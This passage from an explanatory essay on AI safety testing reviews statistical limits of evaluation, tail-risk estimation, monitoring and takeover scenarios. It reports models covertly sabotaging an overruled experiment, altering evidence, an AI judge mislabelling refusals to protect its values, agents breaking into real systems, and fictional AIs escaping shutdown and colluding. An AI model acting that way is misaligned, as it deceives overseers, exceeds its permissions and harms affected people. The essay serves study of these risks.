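| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The last row applies when a single failure would be a catastrophe. To limit the chance of any failure in a million uses to 1%, developers need 300 tests for every use. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the tests would find no failures less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the model before they tested it.

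The limit assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The limit also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Above all, the limit applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled, although a weaker limit holds after a modest distribution shift. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, and the limit becomes 30/n. A quantilizer's hidden cost is limited for the same reason. The weaker limit no longer holds if an attacker can pick an exact input, because that input may be billions of times as common in use as it was in testing.

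Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Großmann describes research on software that predicts where crime will occur. Police record more crime where the software sends them because they are present, and the software learns from these records to send even more police there. A test on last year's records could not establish how such a system would perform, because using it affects which crimes are recorded.

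*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if two hypotheses about a model predict exactly the same results on one kind of test, more tests of that kind cannot show which is true.

### Estimating a rate too low to observe

Testers can measure somewhat lower failure rates with importance sampling, which means drawing from an altered distribution where failures are more common and then correcting for the change. If the alteration makes a failure 100 times as common, each one counts as a hundredth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to language models by sampling from a version of the model that researchers have deliberately made less safe. For harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Testers still have to observe some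 failures to estimate the rate.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate a model's failure rate without finding an input that makes it fail. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. A second system, the catastrophe detector, judges the assistant's suggestions. Normally a red team, whose job is to provoke failures, would look for a request that sets off the detector. ARC would instead have the red team supply a random process that generates requests. Researchers would then study the network to estimate how likely this process is to set off the detector, even if it never does so in practice.

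Suppose the detector reacts only when 20 features of a suggestion are extreme at once, and each is extreme 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are extreme is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too low for any test to measure. But if a single cause makes all 20 extreme together, the true rate is 1%. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers understand the relationships between the features.

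One way to make such estimates is to track the distribution of inputs through the network layer by layer, approximating the values in each layer with bell curves. ARC gives an example where this fails. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that cannot follow the function treats the two answers as independent and equally likely to be yes or no, so it estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

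### Random formulas and selected ones

Estimating such probabilities accurately is NP-hard in general, so ARC does not expect to succeed for every network. It compares the task to estimating how often a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C" is true. A clause with three different variables is true for 7/8 of the settings. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^3, or 67%, for a formula with three clauses. In ARC's example, which has five variables, the correct figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%.

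Multiplying in this way gives exactly the right average over randomly chosen formulas, so it is a sensible estimate for a random formula, even if computing the true figure is infeasible. It can be badly wrong if someone picked the formula because almost every setting makes it true.

Training also selects a network's parameters, so treating a trained network as random would give a very inaccurate estimate. ARC hopes to use randomness as a starting assumption, then correct the resulting estimate step by step with the same information that training used to shape the network.

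Even imprecise estimates might be useful. If a model behaves well only when it classifies an input as a test, it will occasionally misclassify a test and misbehave, so its estimated failure rate should be higher than a benign model's, even if both rates are tiny. This comparison would not work if the detector could never recognise some harmful actions, or if the model misbehaved only on an input that the red team's process could never generate.

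### Progress so far

When ARC published the proposal, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling. It has since had more success with a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic, untrained neural networks with random weights. Its method tracks the average of each unit's values, how the values vary together, and further corrections that would be zero if the values followed a bell curve. The paper proves that for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling when n, the number of units in each layer, is large.

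The new method was also tested on rare events in networks with 256 units per layer. With enough computing power for about 5,700 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives at probabilities close to 1 in 57 million.

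The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The inputs also followed a known mathematical distribution, unlike the messages people send to a chatbot. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees do not cover partly trained networks.

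Jacob Hilton of ARC discusses a more general hope, the matching sampling principle, in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The hope is that researchers can estimate any quantity at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure as by random sampling. Wu and colleagues call a closely related conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

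The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, though the networks are still random. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC's executive director describes its research plan as an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*. Nobody can yet use these methods to certify a large trained model, but rough estimates might help developers train against failures too rare for a red team to find.

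### What a search for failures shows

Most evidence about dangerous behaviour in current models comes from people who searched for it. For their summer 2026 study, Lynch and colleagues invented situations in which an AI agent might do harm, used an automated auditor to test leading models in them, and kept the situations that produced striking failures. They then ran most of these scenarios 20 times on each model.

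In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment on another model, and its managers have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took a covert action once, and the other ten models never did. With so few runs, the 95% interval for Gemini's rate is about 34% to 74%. A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The average rate across those ten models is probably below 1.5%, since they had 200 clean runs combined.

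These are rates within a single scenario. To turn them into a rate for ordinary use, we would need to know how often similar situations arise, which the study did not measure. A model that sabotaged 55% of such tasks would do so about once in 18,000 tasks overall if one task in 10,000 were like this one, but almost never if only one in a billion were.

The results are also a poor basis for ranking models. Lynch and colleagues refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in variations that nobody tried. Grok 4.3 had one of the lowest rates of interfering with the experiment, at three of 20 runs. But in 19 of 20 runs of a scenario about a company founder hiding a suspicious payment, it altered records that could have served as evidence.

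A search can disprove the claim that a model is safe on every input by finding a single genuine failure, as long as the set of inputs includes that scenario. If the search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was, and there is no equivalent of the 3/n rule for measuring that strength.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion made little visible difference. But in earlier research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. A perfect score may therefore apply only to situations that a model can identify as tests.

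### When the scorer has a preference

Developers often use AI models to score tests because people cannot read millions of transcripts. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges transcripts in which a model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said developers would use the opposite label for that purpose, it was wrong 16.7% of the time.

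These errors depended on what the label would be used for, so averaging over more transcripts would not remove them. If a scorer missed 85.6% of the failures in a random test, detecting none in n samples would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 21/n instead of 3/n. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the figures do not describe ordinary scoring. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in about three-quarters of cases, mostly because it declined to choose one.

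### When the test environment is not sealed

Testers also make assumptions about where a test takes place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

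Großmann also cites an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR classed it as misalignment. One agent had noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued because the other agents were doing it.

Anthropic's tests used adversarial inputs but assumed that the models' actions would have benign effects. Security testers can give a model tasks that call for dangerous behaviour because they expect the environment to contain the consequences. If the environment is open, these tasks are more dangerous than ordinary use, since few customers would ask for such behaviour. Even a correct proof, made before the tests, that a model in a sealed environment cannot harm anyone outside it would not have protected the companies whose systems the models entered, because the environment was not sealed.

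## Whether the model itself is noise or an opponent

A trained model is also part of the environment for the people who oversee it. They have to make assumptions about its faults, just as developers have to make assumptions about users' inputs. Suppose three checkers review a model's work, and each misses 10% of the faults in it.

| Assumption | Share of faults that pass all three checkers |
|---|---|
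| Each checker misses faults independently of the others | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three miss the same faults | 1 in 10 |
| The model knows what all three miss and chooses its faults accordingly | All of them |

Testing the checkers one at a time does not show which row applies, because each would miss 10% of the test faults in every case. Giving all three the same 100 planted faults is more informative, because about ten would get past all of them if they share a blind spot, and probably none would if their misses are independent. But this test cannot rule out the last row, because the testers, not the model, choose the planted faults. The last row also requires that some fault escapes all three checkers, since otherwise knowing what each one misses doesn't help the model.

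Even a small shared weakness can let many more faults through. Suppose all three checkers always miss the same 1% of faults and miss the others independently, with each still missing 10% overall. About 1.07% of faults then pass all three, more than ten times as many as under full independence. Adding a fourth checker with the same weakness would only reduce this to 1.01%.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

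Whether real models' errors look more like noise or more like the pursuit of a goal is partly a matter for experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The paper defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

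| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead sampled finished models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the bias-variance formula based on KL divergence. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed.

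The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They fixed bugs in real software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

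Across these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence, but this effect was much weaker, and Sonnet 4 was the only model that did not benefit.

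The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, though the survey measured people's impressions rather than actual behaviour.

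Separating bias from variance also shows when repetition helps. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, averaging ten answers reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.019. If bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.01, the error falls only to 0.091. Adding checkers that share a blind spot fails because averaging doesn't remove an error they all make, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Averaging is also impractical when an agent's actions cannot be undone.

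In the blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They would give more attention to training objectives that reward the wrong thing, since a capable model would pursue these consistently.

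### What the measure leaves out

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 100% on incoherence, even though it rarely makes mistakes and could be extremely good at pursuing its aims. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0%. Varied behaviour can also be deliberate. In the red room of the gridworlds, where an opponent predicts the agent's choices, the best strategy is to choose at random.

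The measure also tends to rise as failures become rarer. Suppose a model's code fails a particular test in a share p of its attempts. Then bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. A failure that happens once in 100 attempts scores 99%, whether it was accidental or deliberate. This does not explain the finding about longer reasoning, because models fail more often on the questions that take them longest, and more frequent failure would by itself tend to lower the score.

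One co-author agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, admitted that parts of the blog post were sloppy and revised it to say that the measure describes only the make-up of errors, not their number. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the main conclusion, arguing that if variance is much larger than bias, any unwanted goal a model pursues will differ between copies and over time, which is safer than a stable one. The exception is a goal that training directly rewarded. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about something its developers did not want. Measured trends, in Sohl-Dickstein's view, are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

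This reply works for a schemer that acts on its hidden aim during the measured tasks. A schemer that behaves well in all of them adds nothing to the error, and one that misbehaves in only a few attempts adds mostly variance. Low bias on these tasks is therefore evidence that a model is not openly and persistently pursuing the wrong goal, but weak evidence that it is not hiding one. High bias does not prove hostility either, because a model can be consistently wrong through ignorance or because its training rewarded the wrong answer.

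The experiments also do not settle why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but for some questions a short argument may be able to make only a few answers plausible, while a long one can make many plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still be real, but it would reveal less about how models fail.

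The measure also combines failures that need different remedies. A model may forget a safety instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger, or understand the situation and still choose badly. To prevent the first two failures, one critic suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision and prompting the model to ask for more information. Any failures that remain would point to a problem with the model's values. The critic expects forgetting to account for most inconsistency in long tasks, but proposed these tests without running them.

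Even if nearly all of a model's faults are random, many of those that get past the checkers may be deliberate. Suppose a model produces a million faults, of which 999,000 are random and 1,000 are deliberate. Three independent checkers that together miss one random fault in a thousand let through about 999 of the random ones. If the model knows what all three miss, the checkers also let through all 1,000 deliberate ones. Deliberate faults are then 0.1% of the total but about half of those that get through.

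### Friend or foe

Overseers often have to decide how far to rely on an AI without knowing whether it is on their side. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025), studies this decision with a medical example. A hospital knows what share of its patients need a certain treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it earns 1 point, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and not treating a patient scores 0.

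The hospital gives the AI an extra fact about each patient that marks out some of them. The AI then reports what share of the marked patients and what share of the unmarked patients need the treatment, and the hospital treats each group whose reported share is at least half. An aligned AI reports the true shares, while a hostile one may lie. The hospital already knows the overall share, so it would detect a lie that was inconsistent with it.

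Nature decides how the mark actually relates to the need for treatment, and it can also be friendly or hostile. The table gives the average score per patient if 30% of patients need treatment and the mark picks out 30% of them.

| | Friendly nature | Hostile nature |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | +0.3 | 0 |
| Hostile AI | 0 | −0.3 |

If both are friendly, the marked patients are exactly the ones who need treatment, and the AI reports this. If both are hostile, none of the marked patients need treatment, but the AI reports that they all do.

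Both mixed cases score 0, for different reasons. When an aligned AI faces hostile nature, the mark is meaningless. The AI reports this, and the hospital treats nobody. When a hostile AI faces friendly nature, the marked patients do need treatment, so recommending it for them would help. The AI can't get the other 70% treated either. The hospital would treat them only if at least half of them needed it, which would be at least 35% of all patients, and it knows that only 30% need treatment. The most harmful option left is to report that the mark is meaningless, and the hospital again treats nobody. In this example, a hostile AI therefore does damage only when nature is hostile too.

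In the main version of the model, nature is hostile whenever the AI is, and α is the probability of that case. If the mark picks out a share q of patients, up to 30%, the hospital's expected score is

(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q.

The hospital should therefore use a mark that picks out the full 30% if α is below 1/2, and tell the AI nothing if α is above 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this rule holds whenever the share of patients who need treatment is below 1/3 or above 2/3 in every group the hospital can already tell apart.

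They also consider a version in which nature is hostile with its own probability, β, whichever kind of AI the hospital has. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the expected score becomes (1 − α − β)q, so informing the AI is worthwhile only if α + β is less than 1. An AI with a 30% chance of being hostile is worth informing if nature has a 60% chance of being hostile, but not if nature has an 80% chance. If nature is certain to be friendly, the hospital should inform even an AI that is probably hostile, because the worst possible score is 0.

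A hostile AI can lie in more ways when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and exactly those patients have the mark. The AI can report that none of them need it and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. This matches the known total, but it leads the hospital to treat the 60% who don't need treatment. The AI could not tell this lie if the mark were rarer.

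| Share of patients marked | Score if both are friendly | Score if both are hostile | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The hospital can do better if it knows in advance how informative a fact could be. In the case where 30% of patients need treatment, the earlier rule gives an expected score of 0 if α is 1/2. The hospital could instead choose a fact that marks about 16% of patients, knowing that at least 16% of any group it creates will need treatment. A hostile AI then can't direct treatment to a group in which nobody needs it, and the expected score rises to about 0.03.

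The AI in this model is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, never simply unreliable. If it instead recommended treating the marked 30% of patients when the mark was unrelated to need, 30% of those treated would need treatment and 70% would not. The score would be 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.12, compared with −0.3 from an opponent. If the AI is either noisy in this way or aligned with friendly nature, informing it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it is noisy is below about 71%. The limit is 50% for an opponent, so a hospital that mistakes noise for hostility will sometimes reject useful advice. The model also covers only a single decision, so the hospital cannot learn from the AI's record.

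### An opponent with limited abilities

Oversight designed for a hostile model assumes that the model will exploit any weakness it can find, but that what it can find and do is limited.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines this kind of assumption with others to argue that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Without them, even a hostile model could do only limited damage. The report also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, which is a claim about what training tends to produce. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" in the case of unknown pervasive misalignment.

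Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" judgement with four arguments, each of which concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. As with the three checkers, the four arguments are strong together only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If models can recognise tests, both the alignment tests and the reassuring record of earlier models could be misleading, and Anthropic lists such awareness among the limitations of its analysis.

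In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

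Their judgement is only about what models can do, so it is compatible with the adversarial assumption about their aims and does not support treating their faults as noise. In the example with the checkers, it means that the model could not find a fault that passes all three, or could not do much damage with one, even if it tried. That is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from a particular model, but not to expect that a more capable model with the same aims would be safe.

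The judgement also needs a benign assumption about the tests, because a model that deliberately did badly in them would seem less capable than it was. A model needs some covert ability to underperform consistently without being detected, so poor results are still evidence of weakness. But they are weaker evidence if the model may be an opponent than if its mistakes are random. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

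The limits on capability may not last long either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to such research were also becoming harder to measure. Overseers who rely on a model's weakness therefore have to check that each new model is still too weak.

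## Takeover scenarios and what everyone else does

If a company's overseers miss the point at which a model becomes dangerous, other people may still stop it. Rival companies, governments, armies, hospitals and the public are all part of the model's environment, and every account of an AI takeover assumes something about what they do. A takeover means that AI systems come to decide what happens in the world instead of people, whether they kill people or only leave them unable to interfere.

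The argument that this could happen has four main premises:

1. Some very capable AI systems are misaligned in ways that give them a reason to seek control.
2. Enough of these systems act together.
3. Their means of attack outrun everyone else's means of defence.
4. People and institutions respond too little or too late.

The power-seeking theorems are relevant only to the first premise, and even that premise depends partly on how developers respond to warning signs. The table shows what each premise looks like in three kinds of world where the AI is an opponent.

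| Premise | Others are passive | Others act without regard to the AI | Others respond to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems exist | Developers ignore warning signs | Some developers happen to get alignment right | Developers search for misalignment and withdraw models that show it |
| They act together | Nobody keeps them apart | Their aims may or may not be compatible | People isolate them, or offer one a deal to expose the rest |
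| Attack outruns defence | Defences stay as they are | Defences improve because of ordinary disease and crime | Defenders close the routes an AI would use |
| The response comes too late | Nobody acts | Leaks and accidents sometimes expose the plan | Each exposure brings more scrutiny |

Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises gives the probability of a takeover only if the premises are independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, multiplying gives about 6%. But suppose one company has a 50% chance of getting far ahead of all the others. If it does, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four are true is about 33%.

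### Disaster by default and success by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has written both a pessimistic and a fairly hopeful account. In the first, he argues that disaster is likely if developers build very powerful AI with methods like today's and don't take specific countermeasures.

His reasoning starts with raters' mistakes during training. Suppose a person who rates a model's answers is wrong about 2% of the questions. A model that always tells the truth gets a good rating 98% of the time, while one that predicts what the rater believes gets a good rating every time, so training favours the second. Developers could have a panel check every hundredth answer, but then training would favour answers that convince the panel. Developers would also correct the deception they noticed and reward the deception they missed, so the remaining warning signs could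 be hard to interpret.

Karnofsky leaves out countermeasures partly to keep the analysis simple, so the developers in his account are largely passive. He also fears that commercial pressure will keep real countermeasures to a minimum. Someone could reject that forecast and still accept the reasoning about training.

In his hopeful account, Karnofsky assumes that the AI safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, but he still thinks the chance of avoiding a takeover is above 10%. Developers might search hard for inputs that cause bad behaviour, train models on their own internal states, and train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other models are dangerous. If such measures produced safe systems of roughly human ability, these could outnumber the misaligned ones. The safe systems could then strengthen their advantage by doing alignment research, helping enforce safety standards,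 and finding security holes before attackers do.

He lists three ways this could fail. AI might jump far past human ability before anyone has safe human-level systems, human-level systems might already have ambitious aims of their own, or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could win. He considers each plausible but less than 50% likely.

The two accounts are compatible, since imperfect countermeasures could make a likely disaster much less likely. But they treat weaknesses differently. Karnofsky acknowledges that the second lacks a security mindset, and compares society's response to a mosquito net with holes, which may still prevent malaria. Such a net works against insects that arrive more or less at random, but would be much less useful against an animal that looked for the holes. His hope therefore depends on limits to what the opponent can do. For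 instance, he suggests that models with human-level ability may be unable to disguise their internal states, though he expects this disguise to be easier for more advanced models.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the takeover argument into a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 secretly works against the company to keep doing research and gain influence.

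Researchers find evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and makes a secret agreement with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The two build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In a second ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control.

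The world in this story is only partly passive. Members of Congress issue subpoenas, America's allies demand a pause, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty. These responses fail because the people who control the model trust it and fear losing the race.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same story, medicine has cured most diseases by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

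He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immunity in the airways by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. His overall range is 10 to 20, and he says this would stop even measles. By the usual estimate, one measles case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to 1 or less, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would still spread. An attacker could also choose a disease that the tests miss, which would remove the factor of 3 for warnings and leave a 6-fold reduction.

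Buterin says these defences depend on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to hack every defence at once. Third, it must not persuade people that defence is unnecessary. He thinks the second is achievable because software developers with powerful AI could find the bugs in critical code before releasing it. For the third, he wants people, beginning with politicians, officials and programmers, to have their own AI systems that warn them about manipulation.

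### When partial defence is enough

Buterin argues that a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. Suppose the AI expects to get 80% of what it wants if it leaves people alone, all of it if it attacks and succeeds, and nothing if it attacks and fails. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. Defences that lower the chance from 95% to 75% would prevent the attack, even though an attack would still probably succeed.

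By the same calculation, deterrence can fail if the AI expects people to shut it down next month. Leaving them alone is then worth almost nothing to it, so a takeover attempt with even a small chance of success may be worth making.

How far behind the defenders are also matters, and how much it matters depends on how progress accelerates. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The table compares a leader with a follower six months behind. Under steady growth, power doubles every six months. Under accelerating growth, a company's power is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months until that power would become infinite. When the leader has m months left, its advantage is therefore (m + 6)/m.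 This is only a crude model of a runaway process.

| Months left for the leader | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 7 times |

A defender who starts the year close enough to be safe may end it too far behind to catch up, even without slowing down.

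### Who builds the defences?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepts some of Buterin's points in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees that an aligned rival that prepared carefully could foil any particular attack, that real events would probably be messier than the story, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only path. He disagrees mainly about whether an aligned rival would exist.

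In the story's disastrous ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has a personal AI that protects its user. Power has also become concentrated by then, and progress is so fast that Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned model, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

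The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a takeover also requires factories and other physical infrastructure, which take years to build, so defenders six months behind might still be able to stop it in time. That depends on whether a hostile AI needs the infrastructure before it can attack or only needs people to keep trusting it.

Kokotajlo also argues that if all the best systems are misaligned, they will be designing the defences. They could run many impressive safety projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop them. Davidson suggested that a company could test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for a separate list. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, the company would have evidence of sabotage and could train against it.

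Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He said outside experts could already list reforms that would stop AI companies from gaining too much power, yet the companies' failure to adopt them does not convince everyone that the companies have bad intentions. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, answered that pressure from nearly everyone would have a substantial effect, even if pressure from a few critics would not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true at a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI. In his story the leadership trusts the AI, so much of the disagreement between him and Finnveden is about the people rather than the technology.

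The test also has a technical limit. It can reveal that an AI is withholding ideas only if people would have had those ideas without the AI.

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest when all the leading systems are misaligned and cooperate with each other. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. One reader suggested that a system might do better by helping people defeat the others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. An equal split among three AIs would give it only a third. A second reader objected that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that the AI meant to keep it. Finnveden also doubted that people would credibly offer so much.

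### Close rivals, and an AI that fights back

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new version of its *AI 2027* story, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which OpenBrain has two American rivals that begin 2027 only a month behind. Agent-4 also resists being shut down. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* it simply gave up, and Kokotajlo admits in the new version that this was a flaw.

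In the new version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. The American president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but it has already escaped. It publishes itself online and offers its services to other governments, and over a dozen countries start using it. The two misaligned systems estimate their chance of taking over at only 10% and expect to fall behind an aligned American model, Elara-3, so they negotiate. They get three-quarters of space, while Elara-3 and the United States keep the rest, along with Earth.

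The share is so large because the two sides see the risk differently. Elara-3 and the people it represents would rather accept a small share than risk a war. The misaligned systems expect to become irrelevant if they wait, so they have little to lose, which is when deterrence is weakest.

Competition helps in this version partly because companies release powerful models early. One of these models causes four deaths in a hospital, and the outrage prepares the public and the government to act when the evidence against Agent-4 appears. Having more companies also gives more chances to produce an aligned model. If each company has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 20% with one company to 49% with three. But the chance that at least one model is misaligned also rises, from 80% to 99%.

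Competition only partly explains the better outcome. Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent, and says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

### Moving dates

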